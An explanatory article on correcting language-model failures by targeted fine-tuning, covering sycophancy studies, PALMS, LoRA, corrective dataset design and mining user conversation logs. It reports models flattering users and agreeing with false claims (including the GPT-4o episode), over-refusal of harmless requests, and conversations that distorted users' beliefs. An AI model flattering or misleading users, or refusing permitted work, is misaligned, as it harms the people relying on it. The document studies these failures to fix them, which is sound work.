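# Patching language model behaviour with targeted training data and user conversation logs

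## What does it mean to patch a model's behaviour by fine-tuning?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on very large amounts of text, put it into use, and then find that it does things they didn't intend, such as flattering users or inventing references. One remedy is to train the model further on examples of what it should have done. A patch is a training update of this kind, meant to change one failure type while leaving other behaviour unchanged. A failure type is a class of unwanted outputs described precisely enough that people can recognise and count them.

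In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave Google's Flan-PaLM models 2,500 plainly false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, and asked whether the models agreed. All but the smallest model disagreed nearly every time. When the researchers added an introduction in which a professor of mathematics endorses the false sum, the same models tended to agree with it.

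Researchers call this sycophancy, and newer models still show it in subtler forms. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement or undeserved praise. The models failed in 26% to 64% of the scenarios.

### Instructions, filters and weights

Changing the model's instructions is the quickest response to unwanted behaviour. Most deployed models receive these instructions in a system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday and began restoring the previous model the next day, which took about 24 hours. In the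 comparison of prompts published by Willison (2025), the earlier one included the instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference".

Instructions can work very well. When Pulipaka and colleagues told the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate dropped from 64.4% to 7.4%. But its replies also became colder, and its failure rate in scenarios that tested whether it acknowledged the user's feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A longer prompt that also asked for warmth avoided most of this problem, though the researchers had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules.

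Other models respond less predictably. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) reports that an instruction to answer objectively increased the influence of the user's opinion on three open models by 8% to 29%. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling models not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked far better.

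A filter checks a model's replies before users see them, without changing the model itself. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) used a classifier to replace offensive replies with a stock sentence or a change of subject. They noted that running the classifier takes extra computing power, that anyone who downloads an open model can remove the filter, and that flagging too many replies spoils the conversation.

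False agreement is harder to detect than offensive language because a sycophantic "yes, that's right" reads the same as an honest one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a reply as sycophantic only if the claim it agrees with is false. Honest agreements make up 29% of its good examples, so a detector that has only learned to spot agreement gets those examples wrong. A useful filter for the professor's sum would likewise have to check whether the sum is correct.

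The third response is to change the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output. The correction is then part of the model and needs no standing instruction or second program. But the model uses the same weights for every other task, so an update aimed at one behaviour can disrupt others. Li and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair*, compare the practice to patching faulty software instead of redeveloping it. Developers can combine all three responses. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* announced changes to training, system prompts and guardrails.

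### The training stages and the loss

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual order of training. First, in pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Then, in supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Finally, preference training uses judgements of which responses are better, either directly or through a reward model, which is trained to predict which responses people would rate higher. Most of the patches discussed here repeat supervised fine-tuning on a small, targeted dataset.

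Supervised fine-tuning works by lowering a number called the loss. For a prompt x and a desired response made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give it as

L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)]

Each term is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the next desired token, given everything before it. Training averages this sum over the dataset. Developers commonly leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, as *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) notes, so the model learns to answer the professor but not to write the professor's messages.

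Suppose the prompt contains the professor's endorsement and the model must choose between "A" for agree and "B" for disagree. The desired token is B, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, so the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.22, and at 0.99 it is 0.01. The loss on a longer response is the sum of the losses on its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.11 + 0.22 + 1.61 = 1.94.

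The size of the correction follows from the same formula. The network gives every candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Xie and colleagues show that the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the model's probability minus the target, where the target is 1 for the desired token and 0 for all others. With B at 0.2 and A at 0.8, the slopes are −0.8 and +0.8. Training moves against the slope, so it raises B's score and lowers A's. If a training step could move the scores directly by those amounts, B's probability would rise from 0.2 to about 0.55, and then to about 0.75 after a second step. Real steps adjust the weights behind the scores and are usually much smaller, but they also shrink as the model approaches the desired answer, so examples the model already gets right change it very little.

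The loss rewards the model for predicting the exact tokens in the dataset, whether or not they are true, and even where another wording would be just as good. If every example ends in "disagree", the easiest thing for the model to learn is to disagree with everybody.

### Why a small dataset can be enough

Today's leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. A few hundred examples can still change a model's behaviour because the pretraining text survives only in the weights, and fine-tuning updates those weights using only the new examples. If the examples differ in subject and wording but share one feature, such as a reply that ignores the user's mistaken opinion, their updates add up along that feature and partly cancel elsewhere.

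The model also has little to learn. Flan-PaLM could already reject 1 + 1 = 956446 when nobody had endorsed it, so a patch only has to make it use that ability when somebody endorses the wrong answer. This is an example of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training selects how it responds. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which about 1,000 examples were enough for this later training, and OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) used 80 examples.

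*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) recounts critics' main objection to the hypothesis, that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a great deal of fine-tuning, more than a change of format should need. For patching, the safer, narrower reading is that small datasets can redirect what a model can already do. Using them to add new facts is riskier, and the layer-wise analysis links that practice to more hallucination, meaning confident false statements.

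A patch need not touch every weight either. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, and B and A are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 numbers to train, or 0.4% as many as W. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unpatched model. Because W never changes, a developer can remove the adapter to restore the original model, or keep several patches on one server.

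Thinking Machines found that LoRA adapters matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, as long as they covered all the weight matrices and not only those in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. The adapters fell behind once the dataset exceeded what they could store, but most patches are well below that limit. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures even when they perform equally well, so two patches with the same test score may behave differently on untested inputs.

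### The working cycle

To patch a model, developers describe the type of failure, collect cases of it, write down the desired behaviour, build a dataset, train the model on it, test the result, and repeat the process.

The description of the behaviour needs care, because "sycophancy" is too broad to patch. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open checkpoints (saved versions of models at different stages of training) and found two behaviours with different origins. Every base model (one fresh from pretraining) deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint with later training. The professor's sum is an example of the first behaviour, and a dataset made only of such prompts may do little for the second.

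A good description of a behaviour also includes a way to count how often it occurs. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) take only the questions that a model first answers correctly, have the user object without offering any new information, and record how often the model switches to a wrong answer. Averaged over four datasets, Llama-3.1-8B switched 70.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 17.1%. A developer who measures a rate like this before training can measure it again afterwards to see whether the behaviour has changed.

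A definition of the desired behaviour has to cover similar cases where the model should do the opposite. Ma and colleagues want a model to keep a correct answer when a user pushes back without evidence, and to give up a wrong one when the user provides evidence. A similar problem in safety training is over-refusal, where a model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

The next step is to assemble the corrective dataset, which contains examples written, generated or selected to change the one failure type. Wei and colleagues turned labelled items from 17 public language datasets into true and false claims, then had an invented professor agree or disagree with each at random. The right answer depended only on the claim. For every five parts of corrective data, they added one part of retention data, ordinary examples that help to preserve other behaviour. A thousand training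 steps took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

People can write the training responses, or a model can generate them as synthetic data. In self-distillation, the model being trained generates its own responses. The developer adds an instruction such as "disregard the user's opinion" to the prompt, keeps the better answers, and trains the model to give them without the instruction.

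Wei and colleagues' dataset is a designed one, meaning that they chose which situations to include. The alternative is to start from interaction logs, which are stored conversations between users and a deployed model. A log might show a user insisting on a wrong drug dose and the model giving way. Failures can show up in explicit feedback, which users give deliberately, such as a thumbs-down, or in implicit feedback, which is inferred from what users do next, such as rephrasing the question. Logs contain failures that no designer would have thought of, in proportion to how often users encounter them. But they are a poor source of feedback on the failure in this example, because a user who has just been told that a false belief is true has no reason to complain. OpenAI concluded that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

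The cycle ends with testing, which can only find the problems it measures. OpenAI's general evaluations of the GPT-4o update looked good and trial users liked it, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.

### Coverage, distribution and held-out tests

A patch's coverage is the share of possible failure situations that it corrects. If a model can agree with a false claim in five subjects, and the user can introduce the claim in four ways, there are 20 situations. If the patched model sticks to the truth in 14 of them, coverage is 70%. The list of situations is the developer's guess, so failures in situations it leaves out don't lower the figure.

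An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the examples used in training. Wei and colleagues trained on claims about language tasks, such as whether a film review is positive, and included no mathematics, so the subject of the false sums was out of distribution. The larger patched models still rejected almost all of them. After patching, the smallest model began to agree with every false sum, even when no user had endorsed it. The format of the sums was still close to the training data, with a professor's opinion at the start and two lettered options at the end. A conversation in which the user argues back over several turns would be further from the training data.

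A held-out test is one that the developer has not used to train the model or to choose between versions of it. New film reviews in the old template would be held out but not out of distribution, so a good score on them would reveal little about how the model handles sums or arguments. A test stops being held out once developers use its results to adjust the model. Pulipaka and colleagues released their benchmark for evaluation only, because a model trained on its automated judge would learn to follow the rules as that judge applies them.

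### Early history: dialogue safety, 2019–2020

Researchers were retraining dialogue systems on their failures before today's chatbots existed. *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (Dinan, Humeau and colleagues, 2019) did this with a classifier that detects offensive messages. Crowdworkers were paid to write offensive messages that the classifier would pass as safe, and it was retrained on those messages, over three rounds of 1,000 examples each. The workers' average score for fooling the classifier fell from 4.56 out of five in the first round to 1.6 in the third. On the full set of hostile test messages, the final classifier had an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 67.6. A classifier trained on offensive messages that workers had written without trying to fool a system scored 41.8. The final classifier's score on the original test data fell from 83.3 to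 78.0. When workers could place their messages inside a conversation, their average rose again to 2.89, because a sentence that is harmless by itself can be cruel as a reply.

Xu and colleagues applied the method to the chatbot itself a year later. Crowdworkers held 5,784 conversations in which they tried to provoke offensive replies, and the researchers used these to train a better classifier. In a separate experiment, they ran a safety classifier over the chatbot's training data. Wherever it flagged a message or its reply, they replaced the reply with a safe one, often an abrupt change of subject, such as answering an insult with an offer to talk about paddleboarding. They then trained the chatbot on the result, and could adjust the mix of altered and unaltered examples to keep safety from crowding out ordinary conversation. The retrained chatbot, which used no filter during conversations,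 was safer than the other generative models they compared it with, and people found it about as engaging.

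## How is a dataset written to change one chosen behaviour?

A corrective dataset should teach a model the desired behaviour without teaching it a simpler habit that also fits the examples. Two early experiments illustrate most of the choices in writing such a dataset. One used 80 answers written by hand, and the other used up to 100,000 prompts built from a template.

### PALMS: eighty written answers

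In 2021, Solaiman and Dennison tried to change how OpenAI's GPT-3 wrote about sensitive subjects (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*). GPT-3 had learned to continue text, not to advise people. When they asked the largest version how to treat cancer, it recommended eating a lot of meat and fat, and added that oncologists almost certainly have no training in nutrition.

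The researchers first chose eight topics, including health, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down a position on each. On health, the model should not diagnose or prescribe, and should oppose unconventional medicine as a scientific alternative to treatment. On beauty, it should treat attractiveness as subjective. The researchers based the positions largely on US and international human rights law, and acknowledged that the positions reflected an American view. The positions guided the questions, the answers and the later scoring, so they had to be specific enough for a writer to follow and a rater to apply.

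The next step was to write 80 questions. Seventy covered broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, for example "Why doesn't San Francisco build more housing?" The other ten, only an eighth of the dataset, targeted the categories where the model had first done badly.

A professional writer wrote the answers, which ran from 40 to 340 words. The researchers gave the writer an outline for each of the ten targeted questions. The outline for "Why does my boss yell?" included the points that people yell because of noise, frustration or even joy, and that the right response depends on the relationship. The training data did not include the outlines. The quality of the writing matters because a fine-tuned model copies weak prose as readily as good positions. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers herself, and the model's output was no better than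 her samples and tended to be more biased.

The finished dataset was about 120 kilobytes, according to OpenAI, or roughly one five-millionth the size of GPT-3's 570 gigabytes of training text. Solaiman and Dennison used it to fine-tune eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters (weights). They trained each version on the full dataset twice. For all but the smallest version, they used four examples per update, making 40 updates in total.

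They chose the size of the dataset after trial runs on the largest model, in which punctuation, answer length and success in answering the question mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. Those are mainly measures of form, so the trials don't show how many examples a model needs to adopt a position on terrorism or medicine.

### What PALMS changed

Any well-written text might improve a model's output, whatever positions it contains. To check this, Solaiman and Dennison trained control models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia, similar in length to the answers but chosen without regard to any position. On an automated measure of toxicity (how likely a reader is to find a text rude or threatening), the control models scored lower than the original models but higher than those patched with the corrective dataset.

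However, the control passages were not answers to questions, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the written positions from the effect of training on calm answers.

For the main test, the researchers wrote five difficult questions per topic and generated three answers to each from every model. Three people rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. The published conference version explains that the third rater served as a tie-breaker. The average ratings for the largest model were:

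| Topic | Original GPT-3 | Patched GPT-3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 | +1.80 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 | +1.36 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 | +1.20 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 | +1.19 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 | +1.08 |
| Abuse, violence and threat | 2.86 | 3.93 | +1.07 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 | +0.42 |
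| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 | +0.21 |

The model improved most on questions about looks and likeability, the subjects of two of the five targeted examples that the researchers published. None of the five deals with terrorism, where the model improved least. This suggests that the targeted examples caused much of the improvement, although the original model also had less room to improve on terrorism. Still, 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match in the training data, so the model wasn't simply repeating answers.

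An answer rated near 4 could still be bad. When a test question described abuse by a teacher, the patched model identified it as grooming and suggested telling the police, but also told the child to be "very grateful" for the chance to make a choice. The researchers picked this answer because its score was close to the average for its category.

The patch did little damage to other abilities. On 12 of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and general knowledge, the largest patched model scored within one percentage point of the original. Its score fell the most on six-digit addition, from 78.6% to 76.6%, and rose on a trivia test from 72.9% to 74.3%.

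The patch introduced new biases. The researchers had the models complete phrases about different groups and looked for the most typical descriptive word for each. For Muslims, the largest original model's word was "Brotherhood", a reference to Islamism, and the patched model's was "Heterosexual". One of the smaller patched models produced "Terrorism". The 80 answers were not meant to teach these associations, and the ratings would not have revealed them.

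The benefit grew with model size. The largest model had the highest toxicity score before patching and the lowest after. Solaiman and Dennison suggested that bigger models might need fewer examples for the same change, but they did not test this, because they gave every size the same dataset.

These results come from 2021 models. Part of the improvement may have come from teaching GPT-3 to answer questions at all, which current models learn before anyone patches them.

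### Making the user's opinion useless as a clue

PALMS changed style, tone and opinions together, whereas Wei and colleagues targeted only sycophancy. Their prompts feature invented professors who agree or disagree with a claim. In one, a 69-year-old professor of linguistics at Stanford disagrees with the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The correct response is to agree with the claim, whatever the professor thinks.

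The researchers randomised the professor's opinion and other details that should not affect the answer. They drew names from a list of 10,000, ages from 30 to 90 and universities from a list of ten. They also shuffled the "agree" and "disagree" options. They kept the wording of the template, the field of study and the multiple-choice format the same.

Randomising the opinion makes sycophancy useless during training. If half the claims are true and the professor agrees with half of each kind, a model gets 50% of the answers right whether it copies the professor, always contradicts the professor, or always chooses "agree". A model that ignores the truth of the claim cannot get its average loss below −log 0.5, or about 0.69 per answer. Judging whether the claim is true can bring the loss close to zero, so training pushes the model towards doing that.

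Data without this balance can cause the failure that developers want to remove. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes training a model on problems about greatest common divisors in which the user always proposed a correct solution. The model learned to praise the user, confirm the solution and work through the steps. After training, it also agreed with incorrect solutions. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a subset of this kind of data for the same purpose. Its test separates questions with no suggested answer, questions with a correct suggestion and questions with a wrong suggestion, because accuracy on the first two kinds would not reveal the problem.

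### Leaving out claims the model cannot judge

Wei and colleagues also removed claims that the model did not already understand. They took 100,000 prompts, deleted the professor's introduction and opinion, and asked each model about the claim alone. If a model answered incorrectly, they dropped the original prompt from that model's training set. This check took nine hours on 192 chips for the largest model.

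If a model cannot determine whether a claim such as "foo + bar = baz" is true, it cannot use the claim's truth to predict the right answer. The loss then effectively rewards agreement and disagreement at random, so these examples do not teach the model to set an opinion aside in favour of what it has learned.

In the test with false sums, the 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM model scored almost perfectly after training on filtered data but behaved erratically after training on unfiltered data. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, did badly with or without the filter. It had scored barely better than chance on the bare claims, so it had probably guessed the right answer for many of the examples that passed its filter.

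The researchers also tested questions with no correct answer, about politics, philosophy and language research. All the patched models repeated the user's view less often, by 4.7% to 10.0% depending on the model. The training data contained no such questions, so the effect carried over to new kinds of question, but it was much weaker than on the sums.

The sums test could not rule out that a model had learned to disagree with everything, because all 2,500 sums were false and such a model would have scored 100%. The balanced training data made this unlikely. Wei and colleagues considered adding true sums, but in preliminary tests the models, especially small ones, could not reliably recognise them even without a user's opinion.

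*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tests for this problem using 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly, with the user tentatively suggesting the correct answer. The researchers found that training a model to be sceptical of users could make it reject true information. With their own method, which also rewards reasoning, a Mistral model accepted 64.8% of the correct suggestions and a Qwen model accepted 79.6%. A corrective dataset for sycophancy therefore needs plenty of examples in which the user is right, just as a safety dataset needs harmless requests to prevent over-refusal.

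### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two examples that are identical except for one deliberate change. The answers should differ if that change affects the truth of a claim, but not if it affects only the user's opinion.

The idea predates chatbots. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) examined models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such models can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. The researchers made this shortcut less useful by adding revised examples, so that the same second sentence appeared with different correct answers depending on the first. A small network trained on only the second sentences scored 69% on the standard test without the revisions in its training data and 44% with them.

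Pairs can also make a small dataset more effective. A model trained on 8,300 examples, including revisions, scored 67.1% on revised test items. Models trained only on ordinary examples scored 55.4% with the same number of examples and 64.3% with 500,000. On the original test, the model trained with revisions scored lower than the one trained on an equal number of ordinary examples, at 73.5% against 77.8%.

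The method depends on varied edits. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that people making minimal changes often follow simple patterns. A model may then learn the few features that the editors kept changing and fail to learn others that matter just as much.

Wei and colleagues' template contains a pattern of this kind. Every true claim said that a text "is" its correct label, and every false claim said that it "is not". A model could answer every training prompt correctly by agreeing with "is" and disagreeing with "is not", without judging any text. The false sums contain no "not", so a model using this rule would accept all of them, as the smallest model did after training. Wei and colleagues attribute that failure to the model's inability to judge the claims. Both explanations could be true, since a model that cannot judge a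 claim is likely to rely on the wording. The larger models rejected the sums, so they must have learned something better. Adding false claims without "not", such as "'this movie is great' is negative sentiment", would have removed the pattern.

### A small example dataset

The six invented examples below are for a patch meant to stop a model from agreeing with a user's false claims. The user in the first three is a physics teacher.

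| | What the user writes | Desired reply | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I teach my pupils that sound travels faster than light. Is that right?" | No, light is far faster. | Agree with the user, especially an expert |
| 2 | "I teach my pupils that light travels faster than sound. Is that right?" | Yes, it is. | Contradict any user who states a view |
| 3 | "I teach my pupils that sound does not travel faster than light. Is that right?" | Yes, it is. | Treat "not" as the sign of a false claim |
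| 4 | "Is this claim true: sound travels faster than light?" | No, light is far faster. | Correct false claims only when a user believes them |
| 5 | "I saw lightning and heard the thunder six seconds later. How far away was it?" | About two kilometres. | Ignore facts that the user supplies |
| 6 | "I hate equations. Why does thunder come after lightning?" | An explanation in words alone. | Ignore what the user wants |

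Examples 1 and 2 form a contrast pair. They have the same teacher and the same wording, except that two words are swapped, which changes the answer. Examples 1 and 4 form the opposite kind of pair, because Example 4 omits the teacher's opinion and the answer stays the same.

The last two examples cover cases where the model should rely on the user. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, made the smallest model repeat users' views 26% more often. They suggested that the training data might not have distinguished opinions from instructions. A patch could cause the opposite problem by teaching the model to disregard users altogether, which example 6 is meant to prevent.

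Even with all six examples, a model could get the first four right just by memorising that light is faster than sound. A real dataset would repeat the pattern over hundreds of claims, with varied wording and supposed experts, and its corrections would not always be longer than its confirmations.

### Who writes the answers

PALMS used answers from a paid writer, while Wei and colleagues took theirs from the labels in existing datasets. Labels are cheap and consistent, but they only work for questions with short, known answers. The model being patched can also supply the answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), researchers asked a model a plain question and recorded its response. They then added a user's preference for a wrong option and trained the model to give its original response anyway. This method needs no answer key, but if the original response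 was wrong, the training reinforces the mistake.

The researchers also prepared a comparison set with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. They found that such outdated answers can be less capable than the current model's and can follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. A developer who reuses last year's corrective dataset risks both problems.

Where correct answers are available, training on them remains hard to improve on. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) introduces a method that needs no correct answers and rewards a model for responses that are more common than its own samples predicted. After this training, user pressure changed the model's answers to true-or-false questions 4% of the time, down from 23%. Fine-tuning on synthetic data like Wei and colleagues' gave comparable results with considerably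 less computing power.

### How many examples, and how much retention data

The number of examples alone is a poor guide to how much training will change a behaviour. In *BrokenMath* (2025), researchers built a pool of 13,000 mathematical examples and drew a training set from it, with 90% of the set aimed at sycophancy and the rest ordinary valid problems. Many of the examples contained a false statement that the model was supposed to detect rather than try to prove. After training, the sycophancy rate of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fell only from 55.5% to 50.9%. The model detected false premises more often but often failed to work out the correct problem. This fits Wei and colleagues' reason for filtering, because fine-tuning can do little to make a model reject errors it cannot recognise.

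Training longer on the same examples can also reverse some of the improvement. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, most of the improvement on false sums came within 500 steps. On opinion questions, sycophancy fell for the first 1,000 steps and then slowly began to rise.

The researchers also varied the share of retention data. On the sums, the larger models improved considerably even when only 16% of the mixture was corrective data. Raising that share made little further difference until they removed the retention data entirely, which hurt performance. On the opinion questions, sycophancy almost always fell as the share of corrective data rose, all the way to 100%. The ratio of five to one was a compromise between the two tests, since the opinion results alone would have justified leaving the retention data out.

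To test whether the patch harmed other abilities, Wei and colleagues used a control much like the one in PALMS. They gave the same models another 1,000 steps of ordinary instruction training with no corrective data. Scores on two broad benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning changed by between −3.6% and +0.7% in the control, and by between −1.6% and +0.6% with the patch. The small losses with the patch were therefore no worse than those from further instruction training alone.

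### Choosing from a larger pool

Sometimes a developer has more examples than it makes sense to train on, for instance when a model has generated them. Li and Wang compared ways of choosing a subset, using data meant to make four older open models less toxic. They tested random selection and four other methods:

- K-Center picks examples that are as different from one another as possible.
- GraNd picks those that would change the model's weights the most.
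- CCS samples from every level of difficulty.
- SAPS, their own method, groups examples by meaning and keeps those farthest from the centre of each group.

The table shows results for GPT-2 XL (1.6 billion parameters) after ordinary fine-tuning on half the data. Its toxicity before fine-tuning was 44.8%. The ± values are standard deviations over repeated runs.

| Training data | Toxicity afterwards | Time to select |
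|---|---|---|
| All of it | 12.8% ± 6.8 | none |
| Half, random | 26.9% ± 5.5 | 0.1 seconds |
| Half, K-Center | 10.8% ± 8.7 | 21 seconds |
| Half, GraNd | 18.6% ± 7.6 | 448 seconds |
| Half, CCS | 27.7% ± 14.6 | 4,003 seconds |
| Half, SAPS | 11.3% ± 9.6 | 3 seconds |

Training on a well-chosen half of the dataset worked about as well as training on all of it, and did less damage to general language ability. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 18.5 to 27.3 with the full dataset but only to 24.5 with the half chosen by the selection method SAPS. Another selection method, CCS, took longer to choose its examples than the 3,698 seconds needed to train on the full dataset.

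Li and Wang conclude that SAPS offers the best balance overall. The evidence for ranking it above K-Center is weak, because the two differ by far less than the variation between runs, and the toxicity test has only 50 prompts. Results also varied by model. On Pythia, the largest model at 2.8 billion parameters, a random half of the dataset reduced toxicity from 39.0% to 30.7%, slightly better than SAPS at 31.8% and the full dataset at 33.8%. On GPT-Neo, the full dataset reduced toxicity from 39.7% to 32.1%, while no half-size subset reduced it below 37.8%.

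The unusual examples that SAPS favours seemed to help reduce GPT-2 XL's toxicity. When Li and Wang trained the model only on examples near the centres of the groups, toxicity ended at 21.8%, compared with 11.3% for examples at the edges. But with a technique that updates only the layers most responsible for the toxic output, only a quarter of the examples in the best mixture came from the edges. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, was much less sensitive to the choice of examples. Toxicity stayed between 36% and 41% with every half of the dataset they tried, but fell to 27% with the full dataset.

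Li and Wang studied only toxicity, and their models are tiny by current standards, so none of these methods is a safe default for another type of failure. Random selection takes almost no effort, so it is the obvious baseline for testing more elaborate methods on the model being patched.

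## How are failures found in users' conversations?

Developers can learn from interaction logs how common a failure is and what tends to trigger it, but no team can read millions of conversations. They use ratings, written comments, users' behaviour and automatic classifiers to find the conversations worth examining, though each gives a skewed view of the failures.

### Rating buttons

Most chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies, but few people press them. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, cite an estimate of 1% to 3% of users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) describes a public chatbot where 31% of users did. Users gave a thumbs-down to only 2.2% of its replies, mostly for being nonsensical or off topic. Crowdworkers judged 6,207 of the unrated replies and found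 82.5% of them good. If that sample was typical, users left seven or eight bad replies unrated for every reply they marked down.

The people who do rate tend to be very pleased or very annoyed. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with 34% positive ratings and an estimated true quality of 83%. A modest difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings can produce a gap of that size. Suppose that 830 of 1,000 conversations go well and 170 go badly. If 1% of the satisfied users and 9.5% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the developer receives about eight thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, or about 34% positive.

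This bias cannot be detected from the ratings alone, because a system that satisfied only 34% of its users would produce the same ratings if everyone were equally likely to rate. Morandi and Viswanathan's method sorts conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all traffic, not its share of ratings. It also needs rough estimates, from outside the ratings, of how often satisfied and dissatisfied users rate. In simulations on a public dataset, the method's estimates of quality were off by 4 to 13 percentage points, while the plain average of the ratings was off by 25 to 43. Without the outside estimates, the method was still off by 22 to 33 points. The 83% figure is itself a corrected estimate, so it is more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measurement of it.

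Ratings also miss failures that users enjoy. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often because they regretted it, as they said in the chat.

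Each rating covered a whole conversation, and the researchers could not tell how the same users would have rated a better reply. Still, the pattern is consistent with OpenAI's suspicion that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

### Written comments

Unlike a thumbs-down, a comment can explain what went wrong. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 and found that 76% had used the thumbs buttons and 29% had written a comment. They deliberately recruited people who had given feedback, so the shares among all users were probably much lower.

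Over three quarters of the respondents were aged 18 to 34, and 63% were men. People who had already worked with AI or data-science tools were more likely to write comments. Respondents commented mainly to contribute to AI development, to report on a particular use and to report technical problems. Social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed reasons. Written comments are therefore good for finding bugs and factual errors, but poor for finding biased answers or harm to people outside the conversation.

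Users also complain in the chat itself, but many of those complaints reflect only one person's wishes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentions that it should be vegan. They used a model to find and sort complaints in real conversations, and it classified 47.9% of them as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest might help to personalise replies, but they don't identify a failure that a patch should correct.

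### Behavioural signals

Behaviour is more plentiful than comments because users produce it without trying, but its meaning depends on the product. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points out that the rate at which programmers accept suggestions is a useful measure for autocompletion but a poor one for chat, where there may be nothing to accept. Developers can measure whether users return to any product, but a drop in returning users shows up late and doesn't explain why they were dissatisfied.

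Chang and colleagues tested finer signals by recording the mouse and eye movements of 59 paid workers every tenth of a second, over 1,336 questions put to chatbots. When two answers appeared side by side, a model given only the text predicted the worker's preference 55% of the time, barely better than chance. A model that also used the recordings was right 64% of the time. Mouse movements improved the predictions more than eye movements did, largely because people have to move the pointer to scroll through a long answer. On short answers, mouse and eye movements were only weakly related.

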